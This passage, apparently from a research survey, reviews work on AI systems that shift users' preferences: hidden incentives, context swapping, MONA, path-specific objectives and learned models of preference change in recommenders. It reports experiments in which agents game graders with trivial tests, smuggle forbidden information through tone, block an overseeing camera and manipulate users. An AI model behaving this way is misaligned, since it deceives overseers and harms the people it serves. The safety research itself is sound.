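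Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if the learner wouldn't learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and training. A myopic learner can have an incentive to change its users, because changing them would improve its results, without ever receiving a training signal that favours doing so. Hiding an incentive differs from removing it, for example by penalizing influence. Krueger and colleagues prefer hiding the incentive to rewarding a system for keeping people as they are, since people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments.

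Their main test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

In this test, cooperating loses the learner half a point now and gains it a full point next time. Spending a month on changing someone's tastes likewise gives up reward now for more later. A myopic learner should always defect, which is the desired behaviour here because the test measures whether the learner ignores the delayed reward.

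Simple myopic learners nearly always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way to tune learning systems, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The learners then often cooperated, especially in large populations. The reward was the same and each learner was as myopic as before, but learners that happened to cooperate built up better scores, so population-based training copied them.

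The outer loop's long view only partly explains the cooperation, which also appeared when selection took place after every step. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so on average it is collecting the reward for having cooperated before. The same correlation can mislead a myopic learner with no outer loop. When Q-learning was set to ignore all future rewards, three of five runs settled into cooperating 80–90% of the time. The learner mostly repeated its last move, so it mostly received −0.5 when it defected and 0 when it cooperated, and it attributed the difference to its current move instead of the previous one.

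Krueger and colleagues' remedy is "context swapping". The designer runs as many copies of the environment as there are learners and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. A learner that cooperates still loses half a point, but the next learner in that copy gets the benefit. Cooperating therefore lowers a learner's score relative to its rivals, so the outer loop stops selecting for it. This works only if there are more learners than steps between rounds of selection and the copies do not affect each other. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of the simple learners, though with ten learners and selection after every step it still occurred up to 20% of the time.

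Context swapping did much less well in a simulated news service. Every article a user saw increased that user's interest in its topic, and users who weren't interested in what they saw became less loyal to the service. Population-based training, the outer loop, produced more accurate recommenders, and it also changed users' interests faster and further. Among recommenders that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, those trained with the outer loop caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it, but below 60% they caused less. Because the experimenters built the shifts in interest into the simulation, the experiment shows only that the outer loop increased them. Context swapping was not effective, and the experimenters concluded that designers need other methods, some of which the next section compares with context swapping in another simulation. Context swapping would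 be harder still with real users, because people who receive different recommendations talk to each other, so the copies would not be separate.

### Letting an overseer supply the foresight

Even a truly myopic agent is of limited use, since many tasks begin with steps that earn nothing. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep the short horizon and have an overseer judge which early steps are worth taking. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In state s, the agent chooses the action a that maximizes

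r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must estimate this without seeing how the action turns out. Later rewards don't enter the formula, so the agent learns to prepare for the future only when the overseer can foresee the benefit.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy whose steps work only in combination. Changing someone's tastes to please them later is one such strategy. The path test for causal diagrams shows that a MONA agent has an instrumental control incentive on the immediate result of its action and on the reward and approval for that step, but on nothing later. An ordinary reinforcement learner has this incentive on every later state and reward. Everitt and colleagues' redesigned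 recommender is rewarded for the clicks predicted from a user's original preferences. Farquhar and colleagues describe it as a special case of MONA with no reward from the environment.

"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same feedback for both. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. A second model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. With ordinary training, the first model learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program would pass. It scored well in training but badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, it scored lower in training but better on the thorough tests.

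In the loan setting, a model rewrote each application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The experimenters arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its decisions became much less accurate when the experimenters switched the nationalities. The MONA model did about as well as anyone could without knowing nationality, and the switch did not affect its performance.

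The last setting was a grid in which the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block its view and push in a second box for extra reward. Agents with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera. When the experimenters made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, so if the overseer has poor foresight, designers have more reason to use the longer horizons they were trying to avoid.

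Even when MONA works, it can keep an agent from taking good actions that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging moves in advance would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval it receives correctly reflects how the expert would do from each position, so it can do more than imitate the expert. But they expect a MONA agent to earn less reward than an ordinarily trained one, and they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time.

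### Where the approval comes from

The results depend heavily on how the overseer forms its estimate. In a variant of the loan experiment, approval came from letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring the copy's decision. The agent again conveyed nationality through tone, and the copy responded to it. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when someone carries it out. The safest version approves only steps that would help the overseer complete the task personally. At the other extreme, an overseer who watches the whole task and rewards the outcome recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

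In practice, the overseer will often be a learned model. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested one on the camera grid. In the data Farquhar and colleagues had released, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of runs under ordinary training. Under MONA with perfect approval, it never blocked the camera and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with two classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as the reward. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

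This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that fails at nearly everything will also fail to cheat. Heath's training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single random seed. Longer training could make the agent more competent or bring the cheating back. Heath also suggests recommenders as a natural application, since they can shift users' preferences over many small steps. But he expects that building an approval signal that measures real value to the user, rather than engagement, will be hard.

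MONA does not stop an agent from changing the overseer's preferences within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate the source of its approval, for example by making a rater believe that an action will turn out well. Suppose the household robot's next action is a speech about coffee, and its owner rates the speech after hearing it. If she gives a higher rating to a speech that makes her like coffee, the robot gains by changing her preference. MONA does remove the gain from changing it today so that she will approve of coffee tomorrow. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to keep steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, but even a very short speech can be persuasive. It would help to have someone who hasn't heard the speech do the rating.

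The owner's preferences could also drift over many steps without the robot gaining anything from it, and MONA does nothing to prevent this. The published experiments don't address the problem, because their approval came from fixed models and formulas, not people who might change their minds. A company could also reintroduce the long horizon that the training left out, by training several assistants with MONA and keeping the one with the most satisfied users after a year. This adds an outer loop like the one in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, which can favour an assistant that happens to make its users easier to satisfy.

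## Objectives that ignore gains made through preference change

A myopic agent gives up every delayed gain, including harmless ones. Designers could instead let the agent plan without a limit on how far ahead it looks, and exclude from its score only the gains from changing people's preferences. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a general way to do this. A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through a chosen variable, here the person's preferences. The agent still takes account of what people want, but it plans as if its actions could not change that.

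In the two-post example, such an agent scores both posts as if the user stayed calm. The polarizing post is then worth 4 clicks and the calm post 5, so the agent shows the calm post.

### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world "delicate" if it is both subtle and manipulable. It is subtle if a reward for it is hard to specify, and manipulable if an agent that sets out to change it can easily do harm. Their example is a person's political beliefs.

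A state can be subtle for several reasons. Its possible values may have no ethical ranking, or it may be wrong to build one into a machine, as with users' political views. A sound ranking may exist, but designers can't write it down accurately. If the state is the agent's own reward function, a penalty for rewriting it may be unenforceable, because the rewritten function may no longer contain the penalty. The law may forbid the reward, since an agent rewarded for moving the price of an asset could be manipulating the market. Or designers may want to divide up responsibilities, much as judges may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

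Leaving the delicate state out of the reward function does not protect it. Russell's recommender earns reward only for clicks, but it still gains by changing users' opinions because these affect what they click on. Rewarding the "right" opinions would be worse, since someone would have to decide which opinions those are and the agent would then have a reason to instil them. A path-specific objective is meant to leave the agent with no reason to push opinions in any direction. It also doesn't reward the agent for keeping opinions fixed, so users can still change their minds for other reasons.

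### Cutting the arrows

The formal version splits the state of the world into a delicate part, Z, and a robust part, S, which contains everything else. At each step, the agent's action can affect both parts, the parts can affect each other, and both can affect the reward. The causal influence diagram therefore has paths from the action through Z to later rewards, so the agent can have an instrumental control incentive on Z.

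The path-specific objective scores the agent in an altered diagram that leaves out the arrows into Z from the agent's present and future actions and from S. If the arrows from S stayed, a recommender could still gain by, for example, building a user's trust to make her easier to persuade. The arrows out of Z remain, because people's preferences should still affect which actions score well.

With those arrows gone, the values of Z have to come from somewhere else. The objective uses the values Z would have had if the agent had taken a default action, written ā. The score for a candidate action a is then

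U(a, Z(ā)),

which is the total reward if the agent takes action a, and later acts as it currently expects to, while Z develops as it would have after ā. (Strictly, the objective subtracts the expected score of the default action, but this is the same for every candidate and doesn't affect the choice.) No chain of arrows now leads from the action to Z, so by the path test the agent has no instrumental control incentive on it.

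This score is a nested counterfactual, like the one used to separate the two effects of the polarizing post. Statisticians already use such calculations, especially in medicine, to separate the effects a cause has through different routes.

The objective can remove an incentive that builds up over several steps. A commenter on *Counterfactual control incentives* describes a site that suggests five posts in a row to a user who leaves if she doesn't click. She clicks on a cat post half the time and on a panda post 40% of the time, but one panda post makes her so fond of pandas that she clicks on every later one. Five panda posts therefore get 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts get about 0.97. If the calculation keeps her opinion of pandas fixed at its starting point, the panda posts get only about 0.66 clicks, so a path-specific agent suggests cats.

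A path-specific objective also helps with the man who always drinks one unit of water less than he aims for. An assistant serving his initial preferences had a reason to make him anxious about dehydration, because a higher target made him drink more. A path-specific objective holds his target fixed when predicting how much he will drink, as well as when judging the result. The assistant then gains nothing by frightening him, but it loses nothing either, so a designer would want to add a small penalty for acting.

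### Choosing the default

The default needs to be harmless. If the default in the two-post example were the polarizing post, the agent would score both posts as if the user were already polarized. The calm post would be worth 2 and the polarizing post 9, so the agent would polarize her, even though it would still have no instrumental control incentive on her opinion.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to fill in the default preferences and show that several earlier proposals each amount to one of them.

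| Method | Preferences in the calculation | When it is suitable | Earlier proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Develop as they would under a trusted policy | Designers can simulate the whole system | Counterfactual learning, decoupled approval |
| State baseline | Follow a rule for how preferences usually change | Designers know how preferences tend to develop | None listed |
| Fixed state | Stay as they are | Preferences change little | Clicks predicted from original preferences, current-RF optimization |

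They consider the policy baseline the most principled method and regard the other two as heuristics. Whichever method designers use, the filled-in preferences must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive to change preferences returns. If designers fill in the preferences that the agent's behaviour would produce, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning.

Among the earlier proposals, the redesigned recommender of Everitt and colleagues protects users' preferences, while counterfactual learning and current-RF optimization protect the agent's reward function. Decoupled approval protects the process that produces the reward by giving the agent feedback on a different action from the one it took. Both actions come from the agent's own policy, so the policy baseline here is the current policy, sampled a second time.

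Context swapping, which moves learners between copies of an environment, is a looser match. It reuses each copy after a certain number of steps, so it weakens the incentive without removing it. Farquhar and colleagues say it works badly over many steps because the copies drift apart, whereas a path-specific objective starts each new calculation from the user's actual state. The closest forerunner is Jessica Taylor's 2016 proposal for an agent that maximizes a quantity while ignoring its effects through one channel. Taylor mostly considered single decisions and did not include a separate robust state that the delicate one could interact with.

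### What experiments cannot measure

To compute a path-specific objective, designers need to know how someone would respond to one post if her preferences had developed as though she had seen another. Experiments can provide this information for a single step. In the two-post example, researchers could measure how people's opinions develop after the calm post and separately measure how people with each opinion respond to the polarizing one.

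When an objective covers several steps, experiments are not enough to calculate it. Suppose a post affects how much a user trusts the site, and her trust then affects both how often she clicks and how her opinions develop. To score the polarizing post, we need to know how often she would click if she had the trust that post produces, but her opinions had developed under the trust the calm post produces. No experiment can give her both levels of trust at once, because each user sees only one of the posts. Testing two groups of users doesn't help, because it can't show how a person's trust after one post relates to what the same person's trust would have been after the other.

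A designer with a simulator can avoid the problem by running the same simulated user twice. Without one, designers have to make further assumptions about how preferences change. The next section describes one set of assumptions that lets a recommender infer such changes from behaviour. If the assumptions are wrong, the agent still has no instrumental control incentive on preferences as long as the estimates don't depend on what it does, but it may serve preferences that nobody has or would have had.

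### Barging past someone for ice cream

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the objective in a tiny environment where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person stands in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. The delicate state is the person's position. The reward function has no term for pushing, so a standard agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path.

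To judge this behaviour, the researchers also calculated an "oracle" return, which subtracts 11 for pushing and which the agents never saw. The test stands in for cases where nobody knows how to write the penalty, although here a designer could have put it into the reward function.

| Agent | Return | Oracle return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | 1.43 | 0.9 |

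The path-specific agent scored each plan as if the person's state would stay fixed. This made the short path worth nothing, so the agent took the long one. The agent's low return is intended, because the reward function leaves out something that matters.

The agent in the last row sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident. It then takes the short path, since the way is clear. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the agent adapts to changes in the delicate state without deliberately causing them. An agent that still took the long path would have a lower oracle return. But the objective would give the agent no reason to pull the person out of the river if it could.

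### Starting again from a changed person

This way of adapting is less attractive when the delicate state is what someone wants. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, but would return to his natural state by tomorrow if the agent took its default action of doing nothing. The agent adds up Bob's ratings at each step, as under the real-time objective, but uses his default preferences to rate future steps. Bob's present preferences are already settled, so showing him one more conspiracy theory today earns 100. The agent plans to stop tomorrow, when it assumes he will have recovered. But today's exposure prevents the recovery, and tomorrow the agent makes the same calculation. It keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist indefinitely, although it never counts any benefit from doing so.

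Carroll and colleagues examine a close relative of the path-specific objective that doesn't restart in this way. They call it the natural shifts reward. It judges each step by the preferences the person would have had at that step if the AI had done nothing from the beginning:

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) × R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

Under this objective, the system shows Bob, a conspiracy theorist, one more conspiracy theory and then never shows him another, because from the second step on it serves the Bob who would have recovered.

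But the objective fails in other examples. An assistant with this objective pushes Derek into becoming a miserable poet, because he would have kept his ambition to be one if the assistant had done nothing. It also shows clickbait at every step to the user who initially trusts the recommendations, because she would have kept trusting them without clickbait. The objective also gives an assistant no credit for helping someone reach better preferences than she would have reached alone. These failures come from judging the agent's actions by preferences that those actions may already have changed, and they can occur even when the agent gains nothing from changing anyone's preferences.

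### Slower drift in a simulated recommender

The second test used the simulated news service from Krueger and colleagues' work on hidden incentives. This version had 10 types of users, 10 types of articles and a population of neural networks spread over 20 environments. As before, users became more interested in the topics they saw, and population-based training copied the best recommenders. In this test, it did so every 10 steps of a 2,000-step run.

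Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust, on the view that it is fine for a service to earn loyalty by being good. They then changed the score that population-based training used to pick the best recommenders. They tried all three methods for filling in the default:

- For the fixed state, they scored the recommenders as if users still had their original interests.
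- For the policy baseline, they used the interests users would have developed if the service had recommended articles at random.
- For the state baseline, they assumed that each type of user came to like its favourite topic slightly more at every step.

Averaged over 100 random seeds, all three slowed the drift in users' interests without meaningful loss of accuracy. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. None added more than 15% to the training time and, as intended, none appreciably changed how loyalty developed. Context swapping looked effective at first because it slowed learning, but it later made the recommenders more accurate and so increased the drift.

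None of the methods stopped the drift. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed users' interests somewhat. An accurate recommender changes them faster because it keeps showing people the same few topics. The researchers could not report an oracle return this time because they had no way to say how users' interests ought to have developed.

The experiment is good evidence that part of the drift came from an incentive and that designers can remove that part with little downside. It is weaker evidence of how large that part would be on a real platform, because its size in the experiment depends on how the simulated users respond. The calculations also used the simulator's exact record of every user's interests, which no real platform has.

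With ordinary training, this recommender tends to attract predictable users as well as to make users more predictable. Because the path-specific objective treats loyalty as robust, it removes only the incentive to make users more predictable. A service that gradually lost everyone with unusual tastes could still score well. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical choice.

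### Stability

Removing an incentive to change people's preferences is enough only if actions with other aims are unlikely to change those preferences for the worse. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability. They compare a state that is manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet.

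They also draw on the difference between safety and security in computing. Making users type a phrase such as "Delete my_repo" before deleting a project makes a website safer, because people rarely type that by accident, but no more secure, because an intruder can type it too. A secret password would help with both. Path-specific objectives suit systems that are safe in this sense but not secure.

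It is unclear whether people's preferences are such a system. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since people already face pressure from many directions and most can think critically. Reward functions that designers can isolate from the rest of the system could plausibly be stable too. A single example can show that something is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no good way to prove that it is stable. Anything that can be manipulated must be unstable under some behaviour, so stability is always a matter of degree. The earlier proposals in the table also depend on stability, usually as an unstated assumption.

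Stability can fail even when most actions are harmless, because an agent doesn't choose its actions at random. Suppose a recommender can pick from ten posts, two of which would polarize a calm user. A random pick would polarize her 20% of the time. If the polarizing posts are no more or less appealing to calm users than the rest, a path-specific agent should polarize her about as often. But if they are the two most appealing posts, it will polarize her every time, even though it ignores everything she clicks on as a result of becoming polarized. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of content that appeals to someone's current view of the world and also radicalizes them, and they call the result an incentivized side effect.

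Carey gives a graphical test for this kind of influence. A diagram with one decision allows an impact incentive on a variable whenever arrows lead from the decision to both that variable and the score, even by separate routes. Any useful recommender meets this condition because the posts it shows affect both opinions and predicted clicks.

### Swords, maces and missing data

The discussion so far assumes that the agent knows how people would behave if their preferences had not changed. A learning agent has to infer this from data, and Armstrong and Gorman argue in *Counterfactual control incentives* that it may get this wrong in the cases that matter. The error arises when preferences and another variable that affects the score have mutual information, meaning that knowing one tells you something about the other.

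Their example is a mobile game that picks opponents for new players in order to sell them expensive items. A newcomer loses to a stronger player who has an expensive weapon, decides the weapon was the reason, and buys one. To stop this, the designers have the matchmaking system predict purchases from the newcomer's original ranking of the weapons.

This works if the choice is between a longsword and a flashier, more expensive sword that is no better in play. The newcomer originally knew that the two were equally good, so the system predicts that he will buy the cheaper one whichever sword he loses to. It gains nothing by matching him against an opponent with the flashy sword.

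Suppose an expensive mace replaces the flashy sword. It is as good as the longsword but requires different skills. A newcomer who loses to the mace comes to overrate it and also starts learning to use it. The system has to predict what he would buy if he had picked up the skills without changing his ranking. But in its data, the skills and the ranking always change together, so the data fit two models equally well. In one, people buy the mace because they overrate it, and in the other, because they have started learning to use it. If the system learns the second model, holding the ranking fixed has no effect on its predictions, and it keeps promoting the mace.

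More data would help only partly. A large enough game will have a few players who lose to the mace without overrating it, but they may be unusual in other ways. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The system might then base its treatment of everyone on what the artist did.

The designers could also treat the player's skills as delicate and hold them fixed. A commenter on the post notes that each further channel they cut off leaves the system less able to increase purchases. If they cut off enough channels, the system might do no better than choosing opponents at random.

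In the comments, the researchers behind the original redesign accepted that it leaves room for side effects. They had already renamed "control incentives" as "instrumental control incentives" to distinguish them from such effects. A commenter replied that the danger was greater than this suggested, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating people on purpose. The mace example supports this warning. Unlike the recommender that picks the two most appealing posts, the system in the mace example does what it would have done with no safeguard, and for much the same reason.

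### Whether a side effect counts as an incentive

A path-specific recommender that polarizes its users as a side effect has no incentive to influence them under the causal definition, but it can still have one under Carroll and colleagues' definition, which counts side effects.

They illustrate the difference with an objective that rewards an agent only for acting as randomly as possible. The agent gains nothing from changing people, but in some environments random behaviour reliably changes what they want, as it did in the simulated news service. The better the agent is at its task, the more surely this happens. Carroll and colleagues therefore say that the objective creates an indirect incentive for influence, whereas under the causal definition the influence is accidental.

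The law similarly distinguishes direct intent from indirect intent. Ward and colleagues describe a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy someone else's car. By their definition, he intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car, since he would have lit the fire even if the car had been certain to be destroyed anyway. This corresponds to direct intent. Carroll and colleagues' definition is closer to indirect intent, which also covers side effects that are almost certain to follow.

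They prefer the broader definition mainly because the narrower one makes an objective look safe only if side effects are usually milder than deliberate influence. They consider this stability assumption hard to check in practice. They add that many real settings don't seem stable, and cite Farquhar and colleagues' own simulation as an example.

The narrower definition also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the agent, as the actor-critic case showed. Carey discusses a similar example from Paul Christiano about a Q-learning system. If the analyst treats the whole system as the agent, it has an instrumental control incentive on the next state of the world. The incentive disappears if the analyst counts only the part that picks the action with the highest predicted reward, although the system behaves the same way. So it isn't enough for a company to say that its recommender maximizes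 predicted clicks and therefore has no incentive to change anyone.

The broader definition is the better guide to whether users will be affected, since a user who becomes polarized is just as badly off whether or not the recommender gained from it. But it also covers much influence that is harmless or welcome. The narrower definition covers the part that designers can remove by changing what they reward. Removing it also leaves the agent with no incentive to protect people from anyone else's influence. Carey notes that if politically motivated creators fill a platform with extreme material, designers may want a recommender that actively counteracts the resulting change in users' views. To get one, they would have to make that change count in the recommender's score.

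## Predicting how a recommender will change its users

A path-specific objective requires an estimate of how people's preferences would develop under a default policy. A company deciding whether to release a new recommender needs a similar estimate of how preferences would develop under that recommender. It could test the recommender on real users, but it would discover a harmful change only after causing it. It could also simulate users whose preferences follow hand-written rules, as Krueger and colleagues and Kasirzadeh and Evans did, but the forecast would be only as accurate as the rules. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll and colleagues propose using the records that platforms already keep to learn how preferences change.

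### From logged choices to a forecast

These records contain the lists of items, or slates, that a recommender showed each user, and the item the user chose from each slate. They don't contain preferences. To infer those, Carroll and colleagues assume a choice model, which is a formula for how likely someone with given preferences is to choose each item. For a slate s and preferences u, their formula is

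P(choose x | s, u) ∝ (share of x in s) × exp(β × value of x under u).

People usually choose what they like, and β controls how reliably they do so. Suppose someone values sports articles at 1 and political articles at 0, and the slate contains equal amounts of both. She will choose a sports article 73% of the time if β is 1, and 98% if β is 4.

The next step is to train a neural network on the sequences of slates and choices. Given everything a user has seen and chosen so far, the network outputs a belief about her preferences at the next step, in the form of a probability distribution. The choice model turns this belief and the next slate into a probability for each possible choice:

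P(next choice) = Σ P(next choice | next slate, u) × P(u | history),

where the sum runs over all possible preferences u. Training adjusts the network so that the choices users really made become more probable. The network never sees anyone's preferences, but it can predict choices well only if its beliefs about preferences change in roughly the right way as users see more slates.

A program forecasts the effect of a new recommender by simulating its interactions with a user. At each step of the forecast, the recommender picks a slate, and the program draws a choice at random from the predicted probabilities and adds the slate and the choice to the user's history. The program runs the simulation many times and averages the resulting beliefs. The simulation can continue a real user's history or start without one.

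If the new recommender produces histories unlike any in the records, the network has to extrapolate. Carroll and colleagues hope that a real platform will have used enough different recommenders to make this extrapolation manageable.

Earlier recommenders may already have changed existing users. If a user already holds extreme views, a forecast that starts today won't show how the new recommender would have affected her earlier. One network therefore estimates her initial preferences from her later choices, and another simulates how those preferences would have developed if she had used the new recommender from the beginning.

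### Why choices alone are not enough

Suppose the woman who chose sport 73% of the time now chooses it 88% of the time. If β is still 1, the value she places on sport has doubled. If β has risen to 2, her preferences haven't changed and she is only acting on them more consistently. Her choices fit both explanations equally well, so we need an extra assumption to decide between them, as Armstrong and Mindermann found more generally.

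Carroll and colleagues considered learning the choice model and the preference changes together. They note that Baum–Welch, a standard algorithm, does this for simpler problems. But it assumes the hidden state changes linearly and has a known number of dimensions, and they expect neither assumption to hold for people. A designer could also forecast only what people will click on, without a choice model, but that forecast would not show whether their preferences had changed.

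Even a correct choice model may not be enough to determine what a user prefers. The predicted chance that she chooses sport next is one half if she is equally likely to love sport or politics, and also if she is certainly indifferent between them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity but say it caused no problems in their experiments, because they restricted the network to beliefs of a suitable shape.

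A fixed choice model can also fail because people adapt to the algorithm. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, gave 750 people a custom music player and told different groups different things about how it learned. Participants who were told that it relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those who were told that it relied mainly on listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adapted their behaviour on real platforms too. Some ignored things they liked, to avoid getting too many similar recommendations. A company that changed its recommender could therefore see people make different choices even though their tastes were the same, and its choice model would lead it to conclude wrongly that their preferences had shifted.

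### A test on simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because nobody can directly observe a real person's preferences to check an estimate of them. They represented each user's preferences and each item as a direction on a circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for an exact opposite.

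The users' preferences start near 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°. β measures how reliably users choose what they like, and it varies with where their preferences lie on the circle, with a peak of 1 at 80° and a peak of 4 at 270°. If a slate contains every direction equally, the average choice is worth about 0.45 to a user at 80° and about 0.86 to a user at 270°. A recommender can therefore gain by moving users to 270°, where they are more predictable, much as in Russell's example.

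The rule for how preferences change comes from an economic theory in which people partly choose what to want. The simulated users tend to adopt preferences they expect their future feed to satisfy, and they expect that feed to contain even more of whatever is most common in their current feed. When every slate contained all directions equally, most users drifted towards 80°. A recommender trained to maximize long-term engagement drove them towards 270°, and a myopic recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

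The dataset contained 10,000 sequences of ten steps each. The researchers used 7,500 to train the network and the rest to test it. Half of all sequences came from a recommender that picked at random from slates concentrated on one part of the circle. The other half came from a recommender that showed an even slate 80% of the time and a randomly picked concentrated slate otherwise.

For comparison, the researchers calculated the best estimates possible from the same histories, given exact knowledge of how preferences change. On the test sequences, the network estimated preferences and predicted choices almost as well.

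They then gave the network a choice model with the wrong values of β. Its estimates were still close to the ideal, though larger errors in β made them worse. The network also predicted choices less accurately when the choice model was more wrong. Since a platform can observe choices, it could compare choice models by how accurate the network's predictions are with each one. But the test changed only the values of β and kept the correct formula, which nobody has for real people. Comparing predictions also can't distinguish between two choice models that fit the same choices equally well, as in the sports example.

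The network also forecast the effect of a recommender that always showed even slates and was absent from its training data. The average forecast for 1,000 simulated users was much like what actually happened to 1,000 users. This was a fairly easy test, however, because one of the recommenders in the training data showed even slates 80% of the time, so about 400 of the 7,500 training sequences should have contained only even slates.

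The recommender trained for long-term engagement was a harder case. Its true engagement score was 7.49, but the learned model put it at 5.58. Judged by what users had originally wanted, its recommendations were worth −0.08, and the model's estimate was 1.28. The model therefore underestimated how far the recommendations would depart from users' original preferences. One likely reason is that a recommender that keeps pushing in one direction produces histories that random slates rarely do. (The next section considers whether such rough estimates are good enough for training a safer recommender.)

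The networks that reconstruct what would have happened from the beginning also did somewhat worse than those that forecast from the present. Carroll and colleagues suggest this is because the reconstructing networks rely on an estimate of the user's initial preferences and must make predictions for an unfamiliar recommender.

### Other accounts of how preferences move

The simulated users follow only one of many possible rules. Others predict quite different results when a recommender keeps showing someone sport:

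| Account | What happens to her preferences | What happens if she sees only sport |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen preferences | They move towards what she expects her feed to offer | She comes to prefer sport |
| Mere exposure | They move towards whatever she sees | She likes sport more and more |
| Operant conditioning | They move towards pleasant surprises and away from disappointments | She grows keen, gets bored and may start again |
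| Hedonic adaptation | They return to a baseline | She ends up liking sport as much as before |
| Reactive user | They move towards what she clicks on, but she clicks less if they move too far | She drifts, then largely recovers |
| Preference discovery | They stay the same, but she learns about them | She learns little about what else she might like |

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, criticize an earlier version of Carroll and colleagues' work for adopting the chosen-preferences theory without discussing whether it applies to recommenders. (The two papers share an author, Dylan Hadfield-Menell.) They turn three effects from experimental psychology into equations. If p is the user's preferences, v the item she has just seen and γ a number between 0 and 1, mere exposure changes p by

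γ(v − p),

and hedonic adaptation changes it by

γ(baseline − p).

Operant conditioning moves p towards v if she rates the item higher than she has come to expect, and towards −v if she rates it lower. The more her rating differs from what she expected, the further p moves.

Psychologists have evidence that exposure to something can make people like it more or less. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, each extra look at a made-up product raised its attractiveness by 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, but by only 0.03 points if something drew attention to how unfamiliar it was. In another, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute into it.

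Curmei and colleagues then simulated a recommender that always shows the item with the highest predicted rating. Under mere exposure, the user's preferences settle on a single item. Under operant conditioning, her interest builds up, collapses into boredom and eventually builds up again. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such cycles, so their equation for operant conditioning may be wrong. They recommend checking patterns like these against platform data, but did not do so.

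They also show why a company might not notice that its recommender is shifting preferences. Under mere exposure, a recommender can keep a user's preferences moving by showing her only items that lie in the direction they have just moved. In their simulation, this produced higher engagement and more varied consumption than a standard recommender did. A company that monitored only engagement and variety would therefore prefer the recommender that deliberately changes its users.

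A recommender designed as if people's tastes never change can also polarize them. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2024) analyse such a recommender, whose users are drawn towards what it recommends. The more it recommends items already predicted to do well, rather than trying others, the more it can polarize its users.

These models mostly treat users as passive. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) instead models a user who notices her opinions drifting and clicks less. In this model, when she clicks, her next opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion, her current one and the recommendation. When she doesn't click, the average excludes the recommendation.

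Suppose the weights are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and opinions run from −1 to 1. A woman who starts at −1 and clicks on every article arguing for 1 will end up at 0. If she then stops clicking, her opinion will be about −0.67 after one step and −0.89 after two. If she cuts back only when her opinion has drifted beyond some limit, she can keep using the platform and stay within that limit.

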